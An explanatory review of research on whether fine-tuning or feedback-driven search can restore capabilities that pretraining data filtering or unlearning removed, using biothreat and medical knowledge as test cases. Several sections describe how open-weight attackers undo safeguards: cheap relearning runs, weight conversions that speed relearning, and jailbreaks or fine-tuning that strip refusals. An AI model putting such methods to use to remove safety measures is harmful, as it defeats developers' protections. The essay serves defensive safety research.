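# Can feedback-driven search rebuild capabilities that data filtering removed?

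## What data filtering removes and what feedback-driven search does

Data filtering removes chosen material from a language model's training text before training begins. Developers use it to keep a model from acquiring knowledge they consider too dangerous to share, for instance about pathogens. Feedback-driven search repeatedly produces candidate answers, scores them and uses the scores to choose or produce the next ones. Most people use it to get better mathematics or code, but someone could also run it on a filtered model to try to recover the ability that the developer left out, with only a way to tell better answers from worse.

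The case for filtering depends a good deal on feedback-driven search failing to rebuild what was removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a proposal for managing the risks of models that anyone can download, ranks filtering among the most durable defenses because "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". That is hard to dispute if read literally, but it leaves open whether the user could build the capability from scratch.

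### How models gain abilities and how developers take them away

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, often billions of them, called weights or parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. This takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and produces a base model, which contains a broad range of information but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training, which comes next, includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs the developer wants and penalizes the others.

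A model can learn skills by predicting text, without being taught each one separately. If it predicts chess transcripts well, for example, it must have learned something about chess. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites a small model of 50 million parameters, trained from scratch on a few million game transcripts, that made legal moves 99.8% of the time and played at roughly 1,300 on the Elo rating scale, about the level of a casual club player.

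Suppose a developer wants a model that does not play chess, a harmless stand-in for the abilities that worry developers. Refusal training teaches the model to decline chess questions but leaves its pretrained knowledge of chess in place. Users can often get around the refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat it, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can train the refusal away.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. One leading method, RMU, trains the network so that its internal activity on the unwanted text moves toward a random pattern, while its activity on other text stays the same. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite several studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning undid unlearning, and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

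With filtering, the developer instead removes the chess text before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a filter for text related to biological threats. A word search checked every document against a list of terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. The strict version of the filter removed all the others. In the milder version, for the last stage of training, a small classifier read the flagged documents and restored those it judged unrelated to biological threats. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training. The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered text and an otherwise identical model on the full text, using 550 billion tokens for each. Comparing the filtered models with the unfiltered one allows a researcher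 to attribute a missing ability to the filter.

Rathi and Radford filter single tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for something dangerous. They either replace an unwanted token with a placeholder or let the model read it without training the model to predict it. Their classifier finds text about medicine, but they want to filter text that builds medical ability, and they acknowledge that the two don't overlap perfectly. Every filter of this kind has a similar gap. Filters also leave traces of their target behind.

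Commercial filtering can be much less targeted than in either experiment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that duplicates, personal data and sexual content were removed, and leaves detection of specific harms to future models. EleutherAI, the research group that led the biology experiment, complains in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that model providers who mention filtering do not publish their methods, how much they removed or the effect on capabilities. Readers can therefore infer very little about what a model cannot do from knowing that its developer "filtered the data".

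### What it means to lack a capability

A model can fail at a task for reasons other than inability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They do not assume that models have intentions. An output counts as trying when it is best explained as aimed at the task, meaning that the answer changes if someone changes the problem but not if they only reword it. On this account, a model that refuses every chess question may still be able to play chess.

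Refusal training alters the model's propensity, meaning how readily it does something it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. In the standard model of test performance, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the level of capability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve and σ the S-shaped logistic function, so more capability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity is neither too low nor too high. In the paper's example, a model must pick the fuller of two pots, a red one holding $100 and a blue one holding $101. A slight preference for red is enough to make the model fail, however well it can count.

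A suppressed capability is still stored in the weights but does not appear in normal use. An absent capability is one the model never acquired. Chess ability is suppressed in the refusing chess player and absent in a model trained without any chess text, although both might score zero on an ordinary chess test.

More testing helps only up to a point. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that it fails all 128 attempts is (1 − p)^128, which is above 5% when p is below about 3/128, or 0.023. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as practically impossible for a model below this threshold. But at a success rate of one in a thousand, someone who drew a hundred thousand samples would expect about a hundred successes.

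A model can occasionally succeed at a task without having the ability to do it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model named UNIFORM that picks every token at random from its vocabulary, whatever the prompt. It could in principle produce a correct answer to any question, but it has almost no abilities, because its correct answers are neither reliable nor connected to the question.

Filtering can also remove a capability only partly. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports on chess models trained only on games without check, an attack on the king that the player must answer immediately. At sizes from 9.7 to 64 million parameters, these models scored between 0.45 and 0.51 for legality, while fully supervised models of the same sizes scored between 0.85 and 0.91. At 163 million parameters, the restricted model still scored only 0.52. The restricted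 models were far behind, but they still learned from the remaining games part of what the missing games would have taught them.

### The search loop

All the methods in later sections have the same basic structure. A model proposes several candidates, a scorer rates them, and a selection rule keeps the better ones. The next round builds on those candidates, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or the budget runs out. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, has a single round in which the model generates n answers and the selection rule keeps the one with the highest score.

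Whether the loop changes the model's weights matters a great deal. Reinforcement learning changes them, so the improvement stays, whereas best-of-n leaves them unchanged and has to repeat the search on every new problem. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and parameters, which implies that changing the weights creates a new model, while a sampling loop only adds a scorer to the existing one.

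In principle, search with a perfect scorer and unlimited time can find any answer, even when the model is UNIFORM. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM would produce one exact 20-token answer about once in 10^94 attempts. The dispute is therefore about how much search a filtered model needs. A filtered model starts far ahead of UNIFORM because it already writes fluent, relevant text. How far ahead depends on its coverage, the probability it gives to complete, successful answers before any search.

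Loops also differ in how fine-grained the score is. A sparse reward credits only complete success, while a dense reward also credits partial progress. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two on chess, using three language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and about 19,200 puzzle positions. The sparse reward was 1 if the model chose the best move and 0 otherwise. The dense reward was the estimated probability of winning after the model's chosen move. The models generally did better with dense rewards, and two of the three failed completely with sparse rewards.

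Hwang and colleagues took the dense scores from a separate network that other researchers had trained on 15 billion examples labeled by Stockfish, a leading chess program. Such a network is itself a strong chess player, so anyone who has one to guide a search needs the language model less. For dangerous abilities, the corresponding question is how much expertise a person, program or experiment must already have to rate the candidates correctly.

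Scores can sometimes replace missing human examples, and AlphaZero is a clear demonstration. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program started from random weights and learned chess without any human games. It played against itself and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and lost no games in a 100-game match against it. During training, it also rediscovered the twelve most popular human openings.

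However, AlphaZero learned under favorable conditions. A single win, draw or loss carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, and AlphaZero needed 44 million training games, which 5,000 specialized processors generated. It was also given the exact rules, which it used to simulate 800 continuations before each training move, exclude illegal moves and detect when a game was over. Few subjects outside board games have a scorer that is exact, instant and free.

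The language models of Hwang and colleagues did much worse, even with an expert scorer. All of them leveled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, compared with 66.5% for chess models rated around 1,800 Elo. The underlying models got 0% right when asked to write out the position after one to five given moves. Hwang and colleagues suspect that pretraining had included too little chess for reinforcement learning to build on. That is plausible, but they did not measure the chess in the pretraining text or test an otherwise identical model trained on more of it. The board test is also strict, since an answer must give the whole position in exact notation. And the models trained on only 19,200 positions, far fewer than AlphaZero did. The result is decent evidence that a modest search from a weak start stalls, but much weaker evidence that a larger one would.

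Fine-tuning on chess data before reinforcement learning does seem to help. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter model and purpose-built data, and the finished model beat the leading open-source reasoning models at chess. Hwang and colleagues had gained nothing from a similar attempt with 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, so the amount or kind of data presumably matters.

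### Three ways for a capability to return

When a search ends in a working capability, that capability may have come from any of three sources, which a safety argument has to treat differently.

*Surfacing* a capability means bringing out one the model already had. If reward training gets good chess out of a model that had only learned to refuse to play, the search has changed a propensity. Getting good chess out of a supposedly filtered model after very little training suggests that the filter missed something.

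*Assembling* means that the search built the ability from parts the filter left in place. A model trained without chess text may still have learned about grid coordinates, turn-taking, other board games and general planning, and a search might combine these skills. This case should worry developers most, because the ability would come back even if the filter had removed every word about chess.

*Importing* means that someone supplied the missing knowledge from outside. The chess data of Dionisopoulos and colleagues is an obvious example, and so is a document pasted into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use biological information when it was in the prompt. The scorer can also supply knowledge, though less obviously. Each dense score that Hwang and colleagues used conveyed a little of Stockfish's judgment, whereas AlphaZero's scorer conveyed only the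 rules and the results. In practice, a single search may mix all three, and it can be hard to tell which contributed most.

### Two kinds of searcher

Which feedback loops a searcher can run depends on their access to the model. A user who only sends prompts to a hosted model can sample, score and revise, but cannot change the weights, and the developer can monitor the traffic, block requests or close the account. Someone who holds the weights of an open-weight model can sample, score and revise unobserved, and can also fine-tune the model, run reinforcement learning on it or alter its parameters directly. The developer cannot recall the copies. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on evaluators to judge open-weight models by what they can do after malicious fine-tuning. Users whose ratings a developer feeds back into training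 fall in between, because they influence the weights without holding them.

Either searcher might simply obtain the removed text. EleutherAI says it does not expect filtering to withstand fine-tuning on unlimited high-quality data, and hopes only that it will hold back people who are short of such data. The harder question is whether a searcher who has the filtered model and a scorer, but none of the removed text, can use scores alone to raise the model to the level of its unfiltered twin on the tasks that the text would have taught. If so, the effort required includes the number of candidates, the number of scores, the computing time and the expertise that went into the scorer. A search that takes more effort than finding the text, or than training a new model on it, would not be much of a threat.

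## Experiments on filtered models: what stayed out and what returned under fine-tuning

Several groups have trained models on data with biology or medicine filtered out and compared them with otherwise identical unfiltered models. Some then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material to see how quickly they would catch up. The filtered models were generally worse at the removed subject at first, but about as good at most others. How long the gap lasts is much less settled. In one experiment the filtered model was still behind after 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, while in another it caught up after about 100,000.

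### What filters let through

Removing harmless text lowers a filter's precision, the share of removed documents that belonged to the target. Missing target text, known as leakage, lowers its recall, the share of target documents that it catches.

O'Brien and colleagues accepted low precision to get high recall. Their list of 6,178 terms, which a language model extracted from research papers, caught about 98% of the target material in labeled test documents. But only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was target material, depending on the test set.

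With a recall of 98%, the number of target documents missed is still unknown, because nobody knows how many the corpus contained. If it contained a million, 20,000 would get through, nearly as many as the 24,453 papers the team later used to try to reteach the subject. The test documents also came largely from the same collection of papers as the word list, so the list may well miss more in other kinds of text.

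Models can learn from very little leaked text. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, which picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in them. This is one reason they filter single tokens, because a filter applied to whole documents would keep a mostly English page along with its French.

They also measured how labeling mistakes affect filtering. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped some of its decisions at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The first small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less. They suggest filtering more aggressively, discarding even text that the classifier scores as only mildly medical. A large enough model can still learn the harmless material from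 what remains, although aggressive filtering made their models somewhat worse at everything.

A classifier that scores well on a test may still make a poor filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labeled documents, so they tested their classifiers on documents written by language models. A large model following written instructions did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But adding the large model as a second step after the small one slightly raised the accuracy of the model trained on the filtered data on weapons-related questions, and the small classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues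 suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

### Scores before any fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%, which is a known flaw in the questions. The team therefore dropped every question that three other language models could all answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also ran a version without showing the model the options, in which they calculated the probability the model gave each of the four answers and counted the most probable as its choice.

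On the 868 biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. With the options hidden, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, so the strictly filtered model did no better than guessing. It did almost as well as the unfiltered model on four tests of general ability, averaging 55.5% against 56.1%. The model with the milder filter scored 34.0% on biology with the options shown and 26.8% with them hidden, and it scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model on the general tests.

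The strictly filtered model still scored ten points above chance when it could see the options. This could be due to leaked knowledge, ordinary biology that helps to rule out wrong answers, or some remaining exam technique. To check whether the filter had simply removed practice with exam questions, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the mildly filtered one extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so most of the difference between the models seems to come from missing biology knowledge.

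Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. They trained pairs of medium-sized models on equal numbers of documents, one model with the filter and one without, and tested them on WMDP questions. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. The drop is 2.9 points, or 9% of the original score, but they report a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

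Subtracting chance is reasonable, since random guessing would score 25%. But the headline figure can mislead, because two-thirds of the measured ability remained after filtering and even the unfiltered model did not score much above chance. By the same calculation, the strict filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed 42% of the above-chance accuracy when the answer options were visible and all of it when they were hidden, although the question sets differ. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work, so their experiment does not show whether the loss would last.

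To measure the effect of filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared their loss, the average error in predicting the next token, on medical papers. An unfiltered model would match their largest token-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. For a model of the same size trained with whole documents filtered out, the figure was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. On two sets of medical exam questions, models trained with either kind of filter scored around chance.

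A simple classifier reading the filtered models' internal activity could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model, but it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which would require hardly any medical knowledge.

### Fine-tuning on the removed subject

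To test whether their models would relearn the biology that filtering had removed, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 24,453 papers, including some that were used to write the benchmark's questions. Each run went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and 305 million tokens. Two of the four runs adjusted all the weights, and two trained only a small set of added ones. At the end, the filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered one. By comparison, safeguards that developers add after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps.

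In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) read this result less favorably. They treat the 305 million tokens as the upper end of what it takes to restore the lost performance, and they estimate that such a run costs about $50. On either reading, computing time is a minor obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues agree that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

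They expect the bottleneck to be data, and they note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. This figure includes the tests, so it overstates the price of the papers alone, but hazardous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. Nobody knows how good the data has to be for fine-tuning to work, so it is hard to estimate how much either consideration changes the price.

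Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Of the comparisons made, this one best distinguishes an absent capability from a suppressed one. Evidently, unrelated training can restore a suppressed capability, and the filtered models had little or no suppressed capability to restore.

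One result fits these findings less well. When O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the models' internal activity that would produce correct answers, the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice version rose surprisingly far. The same attack failed when the models couldn't see the answer options. The team suspects that the attack improved the models' test-taking rather than their knowledge of biology, which seems likely because test-takers can easily exploit these questions.

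One of their failed experiments supports that suspicion. The team added documents containing deliberately false biology to the training text, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores. The models should not be able to learn correct answers from false documents, so they had presumably learned something else, such as how biology questions and answers usually look. A modest rise in a WMDP-Bio score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the removed knowledge has come back.

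Filtering may not durably remove propensities, even if it durably removes knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and generally harmful content, and found that these models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. They suggest that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no particular facts to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request.

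Rathi and Radford used a different endpoint for fine-tuning. They counted the tokens a model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. At 1.8 billion parameters, a document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model that had undergone unlearning, and a token-filtered model, trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens, needed 13 times as many. By this measure, token filtering was about nine times as durable as document filtering, a useful gain but far smaller than one might expect from the contrast between 1/7,000 and 1/30.

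Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the same endpoint and found that filtering gave very little protection. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, after a classifier had removed the documents it rated most medical, which held 20% of all tokens. At the largest size, the filtered model matched the unfiltered model's PubMed loss after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. With token filtering, it took 230,000.

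Glarou and Jaggi's own method, DETER, adds suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the developer takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical text, which makes the model less likely to produce that text. At 1.03 billion parameters, this raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times that of filtering alone, with little damage to general ability. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

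They also found that a model's loss at release is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the missing capability. In one variant of DETER, ordinary training and suppression shared the running averages that shape each update. At 113 million parameters, this variant's PubMed loss was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 for the standard version. Yet both needed only about 1.6 or 1.7 times as much fine-tuning as a filtered model, because nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps.

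### Why 100,000 tokens sufficed in one experiment and 300 million did not in another

The two fine-tuning results differ by a factor of about 3,000, but so do many details of the experiments behind them.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Removed subject | Biology related to biological threats | Medicine |
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
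| Pretraining | 550 billion tokens | About 20 billion tokens |
| Filter | Documents containing listed terms (8–9% of documents) | Most medical documents by classifier score (20% of tokens) |
| Fine-tuning settings | One learning rate | Fastest learning rate and schedule for each model |
| Finish line | Unfiltered model's accuracy on exam questions | Unfiltered model's loss on unseen PubMed papers |
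| Outcome | Not level after 305 million tokens | Level after 0.10 million tokens |

The most important difference is probably how recovery was measured. A model can lower its loss on PubMed papers by learning their headings, abbreviations and stock phrases before it learns much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi measured the unfiltered model's PubMed loss without fine-tuning it on PubMed, so it did not have this advantage. The exam questions test particular facts, each of which may appear in only a few papers.

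Glarou and Jaggi also tracked how much probability their models gave to correct answers on medical exams. When fine-tuning ended, well after both models had reached the PubMed threshold, the DETER model still gave correct answers less probability than the model that was only filtered. Models that reach the threshold can evidently still differ in how much medicine they know.

The unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues had also trained on about 27 times as many tokens, so its filtered counterpart probably had more to catch up on. Model size alone explains less, since the filtered models of Glarou and Jaggi needed slightly fewer tokens as they grew, from 0.13 million at the smallest size to 0.10 million at the largest. The fine-tuning settings may also matter, and a more carefully tuned attack might have made faster progress on the biology questions. The two results are therefore compatible,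 and together they suggest that fluency in a removed subject returns quickly, while detailed factual knowledge returns much more slowly.

### Filtered models of DNA and proteins

Developers also use filtering as a safeguard for models that learn from biological sequences instead of prose. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests, BioRiskEval, to find out how well this filtering works on the version with 7 billion parameters.

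The researchers fine-tuned the model on some of the excluded sequences and tested it on others. When they held back one species and trained on its close relatives, the model took 50 steps, or less than an hour on one high-end chip, to predict the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. When they held back a whole genus, a larger group of related species, the model learned much less. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity (another measure of prediction error) by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. Restoring a capability therefore doesn't require the exact data that the filter removed, but substitutes are less useful when they are less closely related to it.

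Wei and colleagues also had Evo 2 rank mutations by their effects and compared its rankings with laboratory measurements. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation is still weak, but much closer to that of ESM 2, a protein model trained without such a filter. Because ESM 2 is a different kind of model and no unfiltered Evo 2 exists, the experiment cannot show what fraction of a lost ability returned.

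The team could also predict these effects without fine-tuning the model, by fitting a simple formula to its internal activity. They interpret this as a sign that the model already had the knowledge despite the filter. That may be partly right, but the 5,600 measured examples they used to fit the formula also supplied some knowledge, and the experiment does not show how much came from each source.

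Maiwald and colleagues trained matched pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 315 billion tokens. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. For viral proteins, it lowered the correlation on the mutation task by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters but made no significant difference in the three smallest models. Performance on other proteins barely changed.

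Although the filtered models trained on no proteins labeled as viral, they still improved on viral proteins as they got larger, gaining about 36% as much as the unfiltered models did (margin of error 13% to 60%). They seem to have built this ability partly from the data the filter kept. However, the version of the filter used for this estimate left in some non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, so some of the gain could be leakage from those proteins.

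Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Larger models took more compute to restore, both in total and as a share of their pretraining compute. Rathi and Radford found that in language models this share falls as size increases, so it is unclear whether filtering will become harder or easier to undo as models grow.

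The protein results also complicate the explanation for the gap between O'Brien and colleagues and Glarou and Jaggi. At 3 billion parameters, restoring sequence prediction took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations), while restoring the ranking of mutations, the more practical skill, took only 4.8 to 7.1. It would therefore be risky to assume that a useful skill will take more compute to restore than prediction loss.

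### The same function in different weights

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that missing information does not by itself make relearning slow. They measure information as mutual information, roughly the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. If a filter removes every target document, and those documents are statistically independent of the rest, then the trained weights reveal zero bits about them. Their argument implies that a developer could not use even this result to guarantee that relearning will take some minimum number of steps.

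A toy model from their paper shows why that cannot work in general. It has two weights, a and b, and outputs a·b·x for an input x that is either +1 or −1. The correct answer is x itself, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Whether the model starts with a = 0 and b = 1 or with both weights at 0, its output is always 0 and carries no information about the correct answer. Gradient descent then moves each weight against the slope of the loss. With a = 0 and b = 1, the slope for a is −1, so one step of size 1 raises a to 1 and makes every answer correct. With both weights at 0, both slopes are zero and the model never learns.

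Similarly, many different settings of a large network's weights compute exactly the same function. Someone who has the weights can convert a model from one setting to another with little computation and no data or training. The model's answers stay the same, but it may learn faster or slower afterward.

Rosati and colleagues tried this on the strictly filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues. They fine-tuned each model on 1,172 labeled WMDP-Bio questions for up to 293 updates, then tested it on 100 questions they had set aside. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which changed only the order of the training questions.

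Before conversion, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Conversion raised the filtered model's accuracy to 69.3%, closing the gap. On the held-out questions, conversion raised its score from 45.3% to 54.0%, still short of the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The researchers also converted the unfiltered model into a form that learned more slowly than the original filtered model and scored lower on the held-out questions (42.7% compared with 45.3%).

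Early in the paper, Rosati and colleagues call the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found an artifact of how the weights represent the model. This claim goes beyond their evidence, and they later limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget. A six-point gap remained on the held-out questions, but with only 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, so the gap could be real or noise. They also compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model in its original form. An attacker might be able to speed up the unfiltered model too, which would restore some of the advantage of having seen the data.

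The test questions are another weakness. Rosati and colleagues used the full set, including the easily guessed questions that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped. A model trained on more than a thousand of these questions could learn some biology but also learn to exploit the questions' flaws. Making 293 updates on exam questions is also a very different attack from training for 10,000 steps on scientific papers, which the team did not repeat with the converted models.

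A developer who finds that a filtered model resisted a certain number of fine-tuning steps has tested only one form of that model, and an attacker can convert it to another. The choice of form also matters for reinforcement learning, which changes weights in small gradient steps too. It doesn't matter to someone who only samples and selects answers, because the converted model gives exactly the same answers as the original.

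### From supplied answers to scores alone

In all of these fine-tuning experiments, the researchers supplied what the model was missing, as papers, sequences or labeled questions. Someone searching with only scores must find good answers before the model can learn from them. The results therefore provide a baseline for comparison with search. With suitable data, restoring a filtered model cost less than $100 in computing time in the cases that Maiwald and colleagues priced.

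The form of the answer determines how much harder the task is with scores alone. For four-option questions, scores are nearly as good as labels. Right-or-wrong feedback identifies the correct option after at most three guesses, so 3,516 scores would be enough to reproduce all 1,172 labels that Rosati and colleagues used. For open-ended answers, a right-or-wrong score carries far less than one bit of information when nearly every attempt fails. The 100,000 tokens that restored the PubMed loss of Glarou and Jaggi's model are a small amount of text to download, but a searcher would have to choose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, usually without a score until the whole answer was finished.

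## Suppressed or absent: evidence from unlearning and elicitation

Many of the best-known cases of a model regaining a lost ability involve models trained on unfiltered text. In unlearning studies, researchers make a model unlearn an ability and then try to restore it. In elicitation studies, they try to bring out everything a model can do, often after deliberately hiding one of its abilities. In both, a handful of examples is often enough to recover the ability, which can look like evidence against filtering.

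But all of these models had the capability before anyone tried to remove or hide it, so their quick recovery is weak evidence that a search could rebuild something a model never learned. The studies still show how a suppressed capability behaves, and one of them provides a good test for telling a suppressed capability from an absent one.

### How unlearning changes a model

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. RMU pushes the hidden states of unwanted text at a single layer toward a fixed random direction. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write the quantity that RMU minimizes as the sum of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over all tokens t of the unwanted text, where h(t) is the hidden state, u is the random direction and c is a number that sets how far to push. A second term protects harmless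 text. When a question touches on the unwanted subject, the later layers receive something close to noise.

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied RMU at layer 7 of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only one set of weights in that layer and the two before it. This cut the model's average score on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to chance. Its score on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, fell only from 58.4% to 55.3%. Most of the weights did not change, so it would be surprising if the knowledge had gone.

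Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why such changes are so easy to reverse. Hidden states vary a lot along a few directions, which texts on a subject tend to share, and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly shifts the hidden states along the few dominant directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that shift. In a simplified model, T steps of retraining reverse about 1 − exp(−kσ²T) of the shift along a direction with variance σ², where k is a constant. So retraining that reverses 90% of the shift along one direction reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

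### Retraining on some facts brings back others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a way to test whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it. Under its strict definition, a fact is removed only if the mutual information between the model's final weights and the answer is zero. For example, suppose a model has unlearned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the fact is really gone, the final weights would not be predictably different had the true year been 1949 and the model gone through the same training and unlearning.

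Nobody can directly measure whether a capability is suppressed or absent in a large model, so Deeb and Roger test this indirectly. They collected independent facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events, and made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts (628) and tested it on the remaining 157. Knowing one event's date hardly helps in dating another, so the retraining could not teach the model the answers to the test questions. If its score on them rose well above chance, the answers must already have been in the weights.

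For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the unlearned versions ended with at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for RMU and two other methods, one that makes the unwanted text less likely and one that trains on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger also applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought the unlearned facts back. Unlearning may plausibly have taught the model a general tendency to fail on questions of this kind, which retraining on some of the questions removed for all of them.

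The 88% figure slightly overstates recovery, because a model that recovered nothing would still score about 25% by guessing, which is 42% of an original score of 60%. Subtracting chance doesn't change the conclusion, though. When Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on cybersecurity questions from WMDP, their model scored 57.6% before unlearning, 28.7% after RMU and 54.6% after retraining on other questions. It ended with 91% of its original above-chance accuracy.

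Deeb and Roger also checked that retraining could not indirectly teach the test answers. They invented names and birth years, which no pretraining text could contain, and trained a model on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%. Next they taught a model all the invented birth years and made it unlearn them. Retraining recovered most of the birth years after RMU, but less than 35% of the original accuracy after the other two methods. Because the test can come out negative, its positive results are more convincing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned late, in fine-tuning, are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. If so, experiments on newly taught facts will overstate how well unlearning works on pretrained knowledge, which is what developers mostly worry about.

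Researchers have since built unlearning methods that resist retraining much better. The best combination that Xiao and colleagues tried lowered the cybersecurity score to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. Much of the gain came from an existing technique that removes the dominant directions from each weight update. The score after retraining was 37.2% without the team's own addition and 52.0% without the existing technique.

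In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) report similar resistance for toxic language. They train a model until a classifier can no longer tell toxic from harmless continuations by their hidden states, and the effect withstands retraining on 10 toxic or 1,000 harmless examples. However, the models had at most about 2 billion parameters, and toxicity is closer to a propensity than to knowledge.

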